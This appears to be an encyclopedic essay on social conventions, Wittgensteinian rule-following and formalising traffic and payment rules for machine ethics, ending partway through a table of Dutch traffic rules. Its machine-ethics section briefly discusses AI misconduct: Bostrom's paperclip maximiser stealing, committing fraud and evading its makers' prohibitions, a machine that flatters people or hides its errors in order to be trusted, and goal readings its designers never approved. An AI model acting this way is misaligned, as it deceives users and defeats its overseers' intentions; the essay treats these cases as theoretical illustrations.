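# Tacit social conventions and machine ethics: why traffic rules and payment deadlines are hard to formalise

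## What is a social convention, and what would it take to put one into a machine?

A social convention is a regularity that people in a group follow because they expect the others to follow it, even though another regularity could have served as well. Driving on the right is the usual example. Many conventions are tacit, meaning that people follow them without stating them, and often could not state them if asked. This makes them awkward for machine ethics, the study of how to build machines whose own behaviour meets moral and social standards. An engineer who wants a machine to follow a rule often begins by formalising it, which means stating it in a logic or a program so that a computer can derive a verdict from a description of the facts. Several fields, including the philosophy of convention, the sociology of knowledge, legal theory and robotics, help to answer whether conventions are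 hard to formalise in this way, and how hard.

Suppose two cars reach an unmarked junction at the same moment, on different roads. Each driver would rather go first, but either order is far better than a collision, and better than both cars standing still. The wish to cross safely does not determine who goes first, so the drivers need some other way to settle it.

As another example, a woman pays for lunch in a restaurant after eating, then boards a bus and pays before it leaves. Both sellers want the money, and she is willing to pay. The restaurant could charge her at the door, and the bus company could collect fares at the last stop. Yet a diner who tries to pay the waiter before seeing a menu causes puzzlement, and a passenger who offers to pay on arrival may not be allowed to travel. A newcomer could not work out from the purpose of payment when to pay in each place.

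### Lewis's definition

In 1969 the American philosopher David Lewis published *Convention*, whose analysis is the starting point for most later discussion. He wrote it partly to answer the logician W. V. Quine, who had objected that conventions look like agreements, and that people could not have agreed on the first conventions of language without already having a language. Lewis explained conventions in terms of expectations instead of agreement. He began with the coordination problem, a situation in which each person does best by matching what the others do, and there is more than one way to match. Matching need not mean doing the same thing. When a telephone call drops, one person has to ring back while the other waits, and campers looking for firewood do best to walk off in different directions.

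The version of his definition that commentators usually discuss, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out in full, concerns a regularity R, a population P and a recurring situation S. R is a convention if five conditions hold whenever members of P are in S, and if it is common knowledge in P that they hold:

1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects the rest to conform.
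3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
4. Each person wants universal conformity to R, provided that no more than one person departs from it.
5. Some rival regularity R′, which nobody could follow together with R, would have done instead: each person would want universal conformity to R′, provided that no more than one person departed from that.

On American roads, the first condition is that drivers keep right. Taken literally, this condition is too strong, and Lewis went on to give a version that allows exceptions. The second condition distinguishes conventions from activities like eating and sleeping, which people would continue whatever they expected others to do. The third is that drivers' interests largely coincide, since nobody gains from a crash.

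Lewis illustrated the fourth condition, which is less obvious, with party clothes. If every guest wants to dress like the majority and wants everyone else to do so too, their dressing alike is a convention. It is not a convention if many of them are nasty people who also want a differently dressed minority to sneer at, even though none of them would change his own clothes. The fifth condition requires a convention to be arbitrary, as driving on the right is, because the same drivers would be just as content if everyone drove on the left. Common knowledge means that everyone knows all this, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

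Critics have attacked almost every clause of Lewis's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Margaret Gilbert's example of a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner, although few people still send them. Lewis must deny that this is a convention. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their speech is surely conventional even though they know of no alternative. His example matters for machines because it implies that following a convention takes less self-understanding than Lewis required.

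Lewis thought that when nobody has made an agreement, the expectations come mostly from precedent. People repeat what worked last time and expect others to do the same. But a precedent can be described in many ways. Suppose that yesterday I rang you, the line dropped, and I rang back. Today you ring me and the line drops. If yesterday's rule was "I ring back", I should ring you; if it was "the original caller rings back", I should wait. Lewis observed that there are always innumerable such analogies between an old case and a new one, and that precedent works only because people happen to notice the same few. A machine has to notice the same few to continue a human precedent.

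### The side-of-the-road game

A small calculation shows what a convention adds to the purpose it serves. Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. If both keep right or both keep left, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, each gets 0.

| | Oncoming driver keeps right | Oncoming driver keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| Driver keeps right | 1 | 0 |
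| Driver keeps left | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the share of drivers who keep right, and suppose that a driver who meets another at random gets a payoff of 1 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p for keeping right and 1 − p for keeping left, so keeping right is better when p is above one half and keeping left is better when p is below it. When p is 0.99, the expected payoff is 0.99 for keeping right and 0.01 for keeping left. When p is 0.01, these payoffs are reversed, although the car, the road and the driver's wish to arrive alive are the same. The correct act therefore depends on what other people do, which nobody can work out by reflecting on the purpose of the rule.

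Legal penalties may change little. Suppose that keeping left also carries a fine worth f. Keeping left then yields 1 − p − f, so keeping right is better whenever p exceeds (1 − f)/2. A fine of 0.1 moves the tipping point from 0.50 to 0.45. If everyone keeps left, they will continue to do so as long as f is less than 1, because each driver gets 1 − f and would get 0 by switching. Lewis made the same point about the highway patrol. He held that its punishments are superfluous where they agree with the convention and outweighed where they go against it, so driving on the right is as conventional as it would be without them.

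Even so, the rule about which side of the road to drive on is easy to program. An engineer needs one fact per country, which anyone can look up. That fact can change, as it did when Sweden switched from left to right in 1967. The most famous convention in the philosophical literature is thus among the easiest to formalise, so a rule can be conventional without being impossible to code.

The junction is harder. In a simple model, a driver gets 2 for going first, 1 for going second, and 0 if both go or both wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the same payoffs for a dropped telephone call, where each party would prefer the other to pay for the new call. If the other driver will wait with probability q, the expected payoff is 2q for going and 1 − q for waiting, so going is better when q is above one third. But a crash is much worse than a standstill. If a crash scores −100, the threshold rises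 to 101/103, or about 98 per cent. Before going, a driver therefore has to be nearly certain that the other will wait, and a rough idea of local habits will not give that certainty.

A traffic light makes each driver nearly certain of what the other will do, because each sees a signal and knows that the other has a matching one. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and some philosophers, including Brian Skyrms, have proposed it as the right general model of convention. At an unmarked junction, drivers need another source of that near-certainty.

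Even on the open road, safety depends on how the particular car ahead behaves, and the national average is only evidence about that. Smit (2016), in *An alternative to the Lewisian view of conventions*, considers a motorist in Britain who keeps left, as everyone there does, and meets someone coming towards him on the wrong side. Safety, the purpose that normally supports the rule, is now a reason to break it. Smit calls such rules internally defeasible. They are also externally defeasible, because some other purpose can override them. For example, a sensible driver moves to the right to avoid a giant pothole when there is no other car within a mile.

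A defeasible rule holds by default but has exceptions, and no one has listed all of them. According to Smit, every convention is such a rule. He concludes that Lewis was wrong to identify conventions with regularities of behaviour, and that they are rules people follow for the sake of a goal. For a programmer, this means that "keep left" is an incomplete description of what British drivers do.

### Norms, laws and manners

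Writers on machine ethics often use "social norm" for everything from queueing to not killing people. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates conventions from social norms. She classes traffic rules, etiquette and signalling systems as conventions because people in these cases most want to do what others do, so following the rule doesn't conflict with their self-interest. A social norm, in her sense, applies when interests conflict but everyone could gain from restraint. It requires people to reciprocate or act fairly when they would gain by doing otherwise, and it works only while enough of them expect enough others to comply. Unlike both, laws have an official text and formal penalties. The penalty for breaking a social norm, if there is one, ranges from gossip to ostracism.

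The categories overlap in practice. Keeping right, for example, is a convention that legislatures have also made law. Theorists also disagree about borderline cases. In Robert Sugden's example, two academics swap houses every summer, and each would find it easier to leave the other's house in a mess. Sugden counts their mutual tidiness as a convention of reciprocity, but Bicchieri's scheme would class it as a norm because their interests conflict. Etiquette is less disputed, though some of it matters to people far more than the word suggests.

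Bicchieri also observes that prohibitions such as not staring at a passer-by appear in no code, and that foreigners learn them by trial and error. A human or machine watching people follow such a rule sees only that nobody does the forbidden thing. People may not do something for many reasons, so the absence of an action does not show whether anyone forbids it. To find out, the observer has to know what people believe and expect.

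### Rules that regulate and rules that create

Rules also differ in how they affect behaviour. A regulative rule, such as "pay within 30 days", requires, forbids or permits an action. A counts-as rule, which philosophers also call a constitutive rule, gives a fact a social status and has the form "X counts as Y in context C". In *Constitutive Rules*, John Searle says that regulative rules govern existing forms of behaviour, whereas constitutive rules make new forms possible. Tieffenbach's example is that people could eat without table manners but could not play chess without its rules. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since the rules of chess also regulate moving pieces of wood on a board, which people could do without them.

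Searle's best illustration, which is close to the woman at lunch, comes from the opening chapter of his earlier book, *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He goes into a café in Paris, orders a beer, drinks it, leaves some money on the table and walks out. Most of this can't be described in the terms of physics and chemistry. The waiter served beer that belonged to the restaurant, and the customer owes the listed price even if he never looks at the list. Searle calls such facts institutional, because they exist only within human institutions, and contrasts them with brute facts, such as the presence of snow near the summit of Everest. A child who grows up among cafés doesn't notice this complexity, and has to make an effort to see a banknote as mere cellulose with green and grey stains.

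A machine with a camera above the table would register a glass, some liquid and a few pieces of paper changing position. To conclude that the customer has discharged a debt, it needs counts-as rules that link those movements to ordering, owning and paying. Even a short regulative rule such as "Pay before you leave" therefore depends on such rules, and is easy to write in a logic once somebody has formalised "pay".

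### Tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea of tacit knowledge its modern form in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He held that people know more than they can tell, and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. Cyclists stay upright by steering into a fall, along a curve that depends on their speed and how far they are leaning. Polanyi could write this relation down, but hardly any cyclist knows it, and knowing it would not help a beginner.

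The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), thought that this example had misled people because it mixes different reasons why knowledge stays unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge could be stated but has not been, because it is secret or because its holder does not realise that others lack it. For example, a regular passenger may never think to mention that the bus takes only exact change. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, goes unspoken because of how human bodies and brains work. The rider cannot use the formula in time, but a machine with quick enough sensors and motors can, so this knowledge can be formalised even though it is tacit for people. Collective tacit knowledge can be acquired only by living among the people who have it. Collins's example is riding the same bicycle in traffic, where the rider has to judge what other road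 users will tolerate, what a driver's glance means, and when a rule of the road does not apply. All of this varies from place to place and changes over time. Collins argued that nobody knew how to build a machine that could acquire such knowledge.

His distinction separates the tacit from the conventional, which are easily confused. Balancing is tacit but does not depend on convention, since gravity is the same everywhere. Every driving manual states the convention of keeping right, so it is hardly tacit. Lewis borrows an example from David Hume that is both tacit and conventional. Two people rowing a boat fall into a common rhythm, which each picks up easily but would find very hard to describe. Yet someone with a stopwatch could describe it. A convention may therefore be describable even if the people inside it cannot describe it, so an argument against formalisation needs some further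 reason.

### What machine ethics tries to build, and three forms of the obstacle

Researchers have pursued two main strategies for making machines behave acceptably, both described in *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report by Fisher, List and colleagues on a May 2016 seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany. In the first, a constraint-based approach, engineers write down principles and have the system check its actions against them. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are a familiar, rough example, and one of the serious tools is deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The approach is attractive because formal verification can then establish, at least in principle, that the reasoning works as intended.

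In a training approach, engineers give the system cases labelled with the right judgments and let it learn from them. They do not have to formalise a whole moral theory, but they need examples on which people agree, and the trained system may be unable to explain its choices. The participants at Dagstuhl also worried that a manufacturer who builds in one moral code may export one culture's morality to another. This is almost certain to happen with conventions, because a car programmed with the habits of one city will follow them in other cities too.

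Sceptical claims about putting conventions into such systems come in three strengths. Each needs different evidence, and much confusion comes from arguing for one and concluding another.

The strongest claim is that conventions cannot be formalised even in principle. One ground for it is the problem of rule-following, which is that a written rule seems to need another rule for applying it. Collins's collective tacit knowledge is another, if we read his claim about machines as more than a report on the engineering of 2010. Searle denies that sets of unconscious computational rules could describe the structure of social reality, because he thinks people cannot be following rules that are in principle inaccessible to their consciousness. But this is a thesis about how to explain human behaviour, and it leaves open whether a program could reproduce that behaviour.

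Some social conventions are easy to put into a machine, so the claim that it is impossible can't be true of all of them. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents developed the convention that the original caller rang back. A programmer could write that rule in one line of code. Anyone who defends the claim has to say which conventions are different, and why.

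The second strength of the claim is that formalisation might be possible but take more work than anyone will do, because the situations are so varied and the exceptions so many. The roboticist Kuipers makes a version of this claim in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018). He argues that robots that take part in society, including self-driving cars, must follow its norms, such as driving on the right. Some decisions leave almost no time for deliberation, yet the physical and social surroundings are endlessly complex, and simple abstractions may fail to capture the boundary between right and wrong responses. In his view, rules and constraints always have exceptions, and adequate criteria can only be learned. Fisher and colleagues similarly judged that no complete formalisation of common-sense morality existed.

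Both judgments support the claim about cost but not the claim about principle. Kuipers also mentions that costs might fall, because engineers may be able to copy what one robot has learned into another that is sufficiently similar, which nobody can do with people. How high the costs are is an empirical matter, and they are likely to differ for the side of the road, the unmarked junction and the restaurant bill.

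The third strength concerns participation, and it could be true even if the other two were false. Even if engineers formalised a convention completely and a machine conformed to it without error, the machine might still not be a party to it. Lewis supports this at the end of his first chapter, where he says that a child may conform to the conventions of a language without any reason for doing so, and is then not a party to them. On his account, a participant conforms because he expects others to conform and wants to match them.

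How much this excludes depends on the definition one accepts. Lewis requires common knowledge, and Burge's isolated speakers suggest that this requirement is too strict. Bicchieri allows that people mostly follow norms automatically, with beliefs and preferences that come to light only when something upsets them. She proposes a counterfactual test, which asks what a person who habitually tells the truth would do on discovering that everyone else lies. The test also applies to driving. When Sweden changed sides in 1967, a driver who had kept left to match the others had the same reason to start keeping right, whereas a machine with a fixed instruction to keep left would have needed a new one.

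## Why does a written rule not settle how it is to be applied?

The claim that nobody could formalise conventions even in principle usually rests on an argument about all rules. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein set out this argument in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), mainly using the example of a pupil counting in twos. Philosophers still disagree about what it proves, and some writers on machine ethics have drawn large conclusions from it.

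### The pupil who adds 2

In an example from Wittgenstein, a teacher has trained a pupil to write series of numbers on command. He writes 0, 1, 2, 3 at the order "+1" and 0, 2, 4, 6 at "+2", and she has checked his work up to 1000. When she asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She protests, and he answers that he went on in the same way as before. Going over the old examples won't help, because he got them all right. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may naturally understand the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, then 6. He compares the pupil to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

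The teacher can't settle the disagreement by saying that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000. She was probably not thinking of that step when she gave the order, and she can't have been thinking of all the others, such as the one from 100,034 to 100,036. She may have meant that he should always write the next number but one, but this only rewords the order, and they disagree about what the order requires after 1000.

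In general terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. To act on a rule, somebody has to apply its words to a particular case.
2. The words, together with any finite number of examples, are compatible with more than one way of going on.
3. Somebody could add a further rule to specify the intended way. But that rule also consists of words, so it too is compatible with more than one way of going on, and the same is true of any rule added to explain it.
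4. Rules for interpreting rules therefore cannot, by themselves, settle what to do.

Wittgenstein writes that "every interpretation hangs in the air together with what it interprets". In section 201 of *Philosophical Investigations*, he draws a paradox from this. If any action can be made to agree with a rule under some interpretation, it can also be made to conflict with the rule under another, so it no longer makes sense to speak of agreement or conflict.

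Examples without a stated rule are just as open to interpretation. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, ask what comes after 2, 4, 8. Doubling gives 16, and adding 2 and 4 alternately gives 10. They also construct a cubic formula that gives 7004. Such a formula can be built from n² − n + 2, which gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and then 14. Adding the term c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) leaves the first three numbers unchanged, because the term is zero when n is 1, 2 or 3, and adds 6c to the fourth. Setting c to 1165 makes the fourth number 7004, and other values of c can produce any other number.

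An engineer who programs a car to let the vehicle on its right go first has to decide whether a parked van counts. If she adds that only moving vehicles count, she has to decide whether to count a car that is creeping forward to see past a hedge.

### Kripke's version

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the argument its most discussed modern form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out in detail. Suppose that a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quaddition, which works like this:

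- if x and y are both less than 57, x quus y = x + y;
- otherwise, x quus y = 5.

If she meant quaddition, the answer that fits her past usage is 5. Every sum she has done fits both addition and quaddition, so her past sums don't show which one she meant. Kripke calls the suggestion that she meant quaddition crazy, but he thinks that if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. The sceptic allows her a perfect memory and full access to her own mind, and asks her to name that fact.

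She might say that she learned a general procedure, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant something that agrees with counting only for small heaps. She might instead appeal to her dispositions: she is inclined to answer with the sum, not 5. Kripke objects, first, that her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if her dispositions fixed what she meant, 28 would be the right answer for her. Third, her dispositions concern what she will say, but the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine what she ought to say.

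Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, relies on the community rather than the individual. Other people say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and when his mistakes are ordinary ones, unlike answering 5 to 68 + 57. This practice is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does. Kripke did not claim this position as his own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes him as presenting "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke".

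The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a leading objection to solutions like Kripke's, which appeal to the community. If there are no facts about whether anyone complies with a rule, there seem to be none about whether people comply with the rule for saying what Jones means. Even so, the appeal to the community is the part of Kripke's book most directly relevant to conventions, because it makes the correct application of a rule depend on what a group of people actually do.

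### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

Many of Wittgenstein's readers think Kripke's reading stops too early. Immediately after stating the paradox, Wittgenstein writes that it rests on a misunderstanding and that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". In his view, people show this grasp through what they call following the rule or going against it in particular cases. He would restrict the word "interpretation" to replacing one expression of a rule with another.

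John McDowell built his reading on this passage. In his view, the paradox depends on assuming that anything in a person's mind, such as a formula or a picture, must be interpreted before anything can agree or conflict with it. He argues that we should reject this assumption, and that the regress then does not start. G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker, in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984), likewise denied that there is a gap between a rule and its applications. For them, part of understanding "+2" is knowing that 1002 comes after 1000. A defender of Kripke, in *Kripke's interpretation of Wittgenstein*, calls their book the most important of the opposing views.

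Wittgenstein uses the example of a signpost. He says the post is connected to a walker's behaviour by the walker's training in reacting to such signs, and that a person goes by a signpost only where there is an established custom of doing so. Baker and Hacker thought that a solitary person could have the required practice, while others insist that it takes a group. On either view, a person can follow a signpost without a second one explaining how to read it.

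Paul Boghossian has pointed out that this reading also has a difficulty. If following a rule means inferring from it what to do in a given case, and inference is itself rule-following, a new regress begins. Alexander Miller replies for McDowell's side that a trained person applies the rule directly, without inference. But Miller takes the notions of training and custom as given, whereas an engineer would want them explained in terms that leave out meaning.

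Kripke, McDowell, and Baker and Hacker nevertheless agree that a rule is not tied to its applications by an interpretation added to its text. Their agreement matters for formalisation, although they differ over whether anything is missing once we stop looking for such an interpretation.

### The Interpretation Problem

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, apply the regress to artificial agents. Their Interpretation Problem is that any rule or goal is open to an infinite, or at least unspecifiable, number of interpretations. A clever machine may therefore hit on one that its makers would never have approved, even though it is not incorrect. They begin with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maximiser, a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It steals, commits fraud, and eventually uses its makers' atoms as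 raw material. Badea and Artus argue that the machine may still find a reading that evades its makers' prohibitions, however many they add.

Badea and Artus find the same problem in Plato's *Republic*, where Cephalus holds that justice means telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates answers with the case of a friend who lends a weapon while sane and asks for it back when out of his mind. In Badea and Artus's version, the weapon is a knife, and the friend is at the door shouting that he wants to kill someone. The borrower should neither admit to having the knife nor hand it over.

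Badea and Artus take their most detailed case from American football. In the flying wedge, a team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule forbade this and it worked very well, but the authorities banned it because it was dangerous and dull. (Badea and Artus date the tactic to the first half of the twentieth century, but Harvard first used it against Yale in 1892.) They argue that the ban protected values such as skill and flair, which the rules of football never mention, and that people may not have known how much they cared about these values until the wedge threatened them. Tax law develops in the same way, as accountants find schemes within the letter of the law and legislators close them off.

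These examples show problems with rules other than Wittgenstein's regress, in which the pupil and the teacher disagree about what the rule requires. Nobody in Plato's story doubts that "pay your debts" requires returning the weapon, but the borrower shouldn't return it, so the rule is defeasible. Nobody doubted that the wedge was legal either, which is why the authorities had to change the rules. The paperclip maximiser follows "as many as possible" exactly as written, but its makers left out most of what they wanted.

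Badea and Artus also mistake the endless variety of tactics in a game for an endless variety of interpretations of its rules. A chess player who chooses the Sicilian Defence and one who prefers another opening still agree completely about how a bishop moves.

The distinction matters for engineering because the remedies differ. Rule-makers who left something out can add it when they notice, as the football authorities did, although they may notice too late. Adding text does not help if the problem is the regress.

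Badea and Artus add a Law of Interpretative Exposure, under which the risk from misinterpretation by any intelligent machine that pursues goals is proportional to the machine's causal connection to the world. AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, could do no harm by surprising people because its moves had no effect outside the game, but a similar program negotiating contracts could. The general idea is sensible, but they don't justify the word "proportional", since they propose no unit for either quantity. The law also concerns how much damage a misreading does, not how likely one is. A program that marks bills as paid is just as likely to misread a given transfer whether it handles ten accounts or ten million. They recommend giving a machine no more power than its reasoning can handle, perhaps starting with machines that only advise, which is sound whether or not one agrees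 with Wittgenstein.

### Do values escape the regress?

Since more rules will not solve the problem, Badea and Artus propose building machines around values, meaning high-level considerations such as honesty or respect for property. A machine would hold these values explicitly, rank them, and put them ahead of its practical goals. They accept that values are ambiguous and see this as an advantage, because many different actions can be honest and the machine is free to improvise among them. They want designers to convey the meaning of a value indirectly, an approach they call "Show, not Tell". For example, designers could give the machine the goal of becoming a certain kind of character and then repeatedly correct it based on what it does.

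The value "be honest" needs applying just as much as the rule "tell the truth" does. Badea and Artus observe that in football, a rule telling players to interpret the other rules artistically would itself be open to endless interpretations, but they don't explain why a value written into a program would be less so. They also concede that every program begins with symbols, and suggest anchoring a value like property in its legal definition, which is a set of rules.

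Badea and Artus's most interesting suggestion is to replace simple values, such as honesty, with relational ones, such as being trusted. A machine can find out whether a particular person trusts it by asking, so it needs no definition of trustworthiness. But a machine that aims at being trusted may do best by flattering people or hiding its errors. They describe a very similar failure earlier in the same paper, using Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a machine that tries to make people happy by making them smile, and does so by paralysing their faces.

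The remaining part of the proposal, repeated correction, may well work. It closely resembles Wittgenstein's answer that training and custom connect a sign to an action. If so, the training is what helps, and designers could train a machine to apply rules in the same way, so calling the content a value makes little difference to the regress.

### Vehicles in the park and the unstated "et cetera"

Two other ideas about the limits of written rules often appear alongside Wittgenstein's. The first comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who discussed a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park in a 1958 article and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The rule plainly excludes an ordinary car, but it is much less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart said that general terms have a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases,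 which he called open texture. He thought this happens because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and so have not decided what they want in all of them. In the case of the toy car, somebody still has to choose between the children's pleasure and the peace of the park.

Hart recognised the regress, remarking that canons of interpretation cannot remove the uncertainty because they too use general terms that need interpreting. But his view is much milder than Kripke's paradox. Hart assumes that a rule's core cases are settled, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks what settles even the easiest case. If a rule against vehicles in a park is merely open-textured, a program can apply it to cars and refer toys to a park keeper. Once a court has ruled on toys, somebody can add the ruling to the program. Traffic statutes contain many open-textured terms.

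The American jurist Lon Fuller doubted that the core was so secure. He asked whether Hart's rule would exclude a working army truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to say whether the rule covers it without knowing what the rule is for. If Fuller is right, a program that tests only whether something is a vehicle will sometimes be wrong about clear cases, although such errors may be rare.

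The second idea comes from the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he described graduate students who were coding patients' files from a psychiatric clinic according to written instructions. To decide whether they had followed the instructions, the students relied on considerations that were not in them, which Garfinkel labelled with phrases like "et cetera", "unless" and "let it pass". They also drew on what they already knew about how the clinic worked, although the coding was meant to find that out. Garfinkel thought the students were not being careless, because they could not have applied the instructions without this unwritten knowledge.

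The unstated "et cetera" concerns what instructions leave out, so it can cause trouble even when every word is clear. Garfinkel also had evidence that these omissions are harder to fill in than they seem. He asked students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers understood they were talking about. In one conversation, a husband told his wife that their son had managed to put a penny in a parking meter that day without being picked up. To explain this, the student had to add that the boy was four, that they had parked in a metered zone on the way home from nursery school, and that he had always needed lifting to reach the slot before. When Garfinkel demanded more precision, each explanation needed further explanation, and the students eventually gave up and said the task was impossible.

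Garfinkel's exercise is more useful evidence about conventions than the regress, because in it people tried to write down their ordinary understanding and failed. But its force depends on how complete the account must be. Garfinkel kept asking for more, a demand no one can satisfy, whereas a programmer can stop when the program behaves acceptably. The exercise shows that the unstated background is large and that people cannot list it on request, but not how much of it a machine needs to accept coins at a parking meter.

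### Why calculators work

The regress alone does not show that machines will fail at moral or social rules, because the same argument would show that nobody can program addition, which pocket calculators perform. "Add the two numbers" is a rule whose words do not settle their own application, so Wittgenstein's argument applies to it too. He and Kripke chose arithmetic because it seems the least likely place for doubt. People, too, learn to add from a finite number of lessons.

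A calculator succeeds because it does not have to interpret anything. A programmer's instructions are translated several times until they set switches in a circuit, whose construction determines how it reacts to an electrical signal. According to Wittgenstein, training similarly brings explanations to an end in a person.

Kripke argued that we can't establish that a woman means addition by saying she works like an adding machine, because the same question arises about the machine. A real device has finitely many parts and breaks down. Wittgenstein had already noted that people tend to imagine a machine as containing all its future movements, as it does in a diagram, and forget that actual parts bend and melt. If a worn calculator displays 5 for 68 + 57, its circuits explain that answer as fully as a good calculator's circuits explain 125, and we call the 5 a fault because we already know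 what addition is.

This reply is right about what makes an answer correct, but an engineer who only wants correct answers can leave that to the device's users. She needs them to agree on which outputs are right, a way to test some of the outputs, and good reason to expect the device to give the answers users would give in cases she hasn't tested. With addition, she has all three. This doesn't settle whether the calculator is following a rule or only conforming to one, but the customer with five apples doesn't need to know.

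### What would have to be different about social rules

To reach a conclusion about conventions in particular, the argument needs a premise that is true of them and false of addition.

One possible premise is that the rival readings of a social rule are more reasonable than those of an arithmetical one. In 1983 Lewis answered Kripke's puzzle by saying that adding is a better candidate than quadding for what someone means because it is more natural, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections, including Boghossian's doubt that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Lewis's answer is still hard to fault as a practical guide, since no engineer has to plan for customers who quadd. But in the case of the dropped telephone call, "I ring back" and "the original caller rings back" are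 equally simple, and only the habits of the town decide between them. The engineer can ask the residents, so the premise shows that she needs information about their practice, but not that she can't get it.

Another possible reason is that practice changes. Unlike the sum of 68 and 57, the order in which drivers take turns at a junction may be different next year, and a program with fixed rules would then go out of date. A program that takes current habits as an input can keep up if somebody can measure those habits and describe the situation well enough to know which of them apply. Both tasks may take a lot of work, and the experience of Garfinkel's students suggests that the second will, but this is a practical limit.

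An argument that practices cannot be fully formalised even in principle would need the premise that no statement of a practice, however long, matches the judgments of the people who take part in it. McDowell argued for something like this in "Virtue and Reason" (1979), drawing on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. He held that nobody could reduce a good person's outlook to a code. However subtle the code, he argued, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike people as wrong, and not necessarily because they were mistaken about the code. His claim was about virtue, but a defender could extend it to tact, or to judging when another driver has lost patience.

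Neighbouring subjects do have proofs of limits in principle, but of a different kind. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates one such limit with a salad bar. If the taste of a salad depends on the whole combination, 30 ingredients allow 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823, salads, and someone who imagined one per second would need about 34 years to find the best. Stenseke argues that many moral problems grow in this way, that others are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could solve them in every case, and that perfect moral machines are therefore impossible. In the salad example, the rule "choose the best" is clear, and the obstacle is the amount of computation. A person faces the same obstacle as a machine, and both can avoid it by accepting a good salad instead of the best one.

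McDowell offered no proof of that kind, and his conclusion concerns codes that somebody can state and then apply mechanically. Finite human brains produce these judgments. Unless brains do something that no program can imitate, some program could in principle produce much the same judgments, even if nobody could read a code of conduct in it. The regress gives no reason to think that brains do anything of that sort.

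## How much of traffic law can be written as formal rules?

Real traffic codes are a fuller test of how far formalisation can go than Hart's invented park rule. They are also relatively easy to formalise. Drivers have to coordinate in seconds, without time to reason from first principles, so legislators write most traffic rules in concrete terms. The rules seldom mention what a driver knew or intended. A traffic code is also shorter than tax or social security law, and legislatures change it less often.

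Dutch traffic law is a good example, and it broadly resembles that of other European countries. The Road Traffic Act of 1994 has a few general provisions on how to drive. The Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations of 1990, which rank below the Act, contain the detailed rules.

### Precise rules and open terms

Many of the Regulations could go into a program almost as they stand. At a junction, Article 15 requires drivers to give way to traffic from the right, except that drivers on an unpaved road give way to those on a paved one and everyone gives way to trams. Two Dutch drivers who reach an unmarked junction on crossing roads therefore know who goes first. But when a car stands on each of the four arms of a crossroads, every driver has somebody on the right, so nobody may go. A program that tested the rule on every arrangement of cars would find this deadlock, which drivers usually resolve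 with a wave of the hand.

Other articles contain terms that are harder to program. Article 3 requires drivers to keep right as much as possible. This means as far right as is reasonable, given the parked cars, the cyclists and the state of the road. Nobody reads it as requiring a car to drive with its wheels in the gutter, even though that is physically possible. Several more articles require similar judgment.

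| Article of the Regulations | Rule | What a program has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Keep right as much as possible | How far right is reasonable in this traffic |
| 16 | Do not cut across a military column or a motorised funeral procession | Whether a line of cars is one of these |
| 28 | Give sound or light signals only to avert danger | Whether danger threatens |
| 43 | Use the hard shoulder of a motorway only in an emergency | Whether the situation is an emergency |
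| 49 | Give way to people who move with difficulty | Whether this pedestrian does |
| 57 | Make no unnecessary noise | Which noise is necessary |
| 68 | Stop at a yellow light unless the car is too close to stop reasonably | How hard it is reasonable to brake |

Only some of these terms are open-textured in Hart's sense. People rarely disagree about whether they are looking at a funeral procession, so the difficulty with Article 16 is recognising one from camera images. Better computer vision reduces that difficulty without any change to the rule. The term "unnecessary noise" is open-textured, so what counts as unnecessary can't be settled with a camera.

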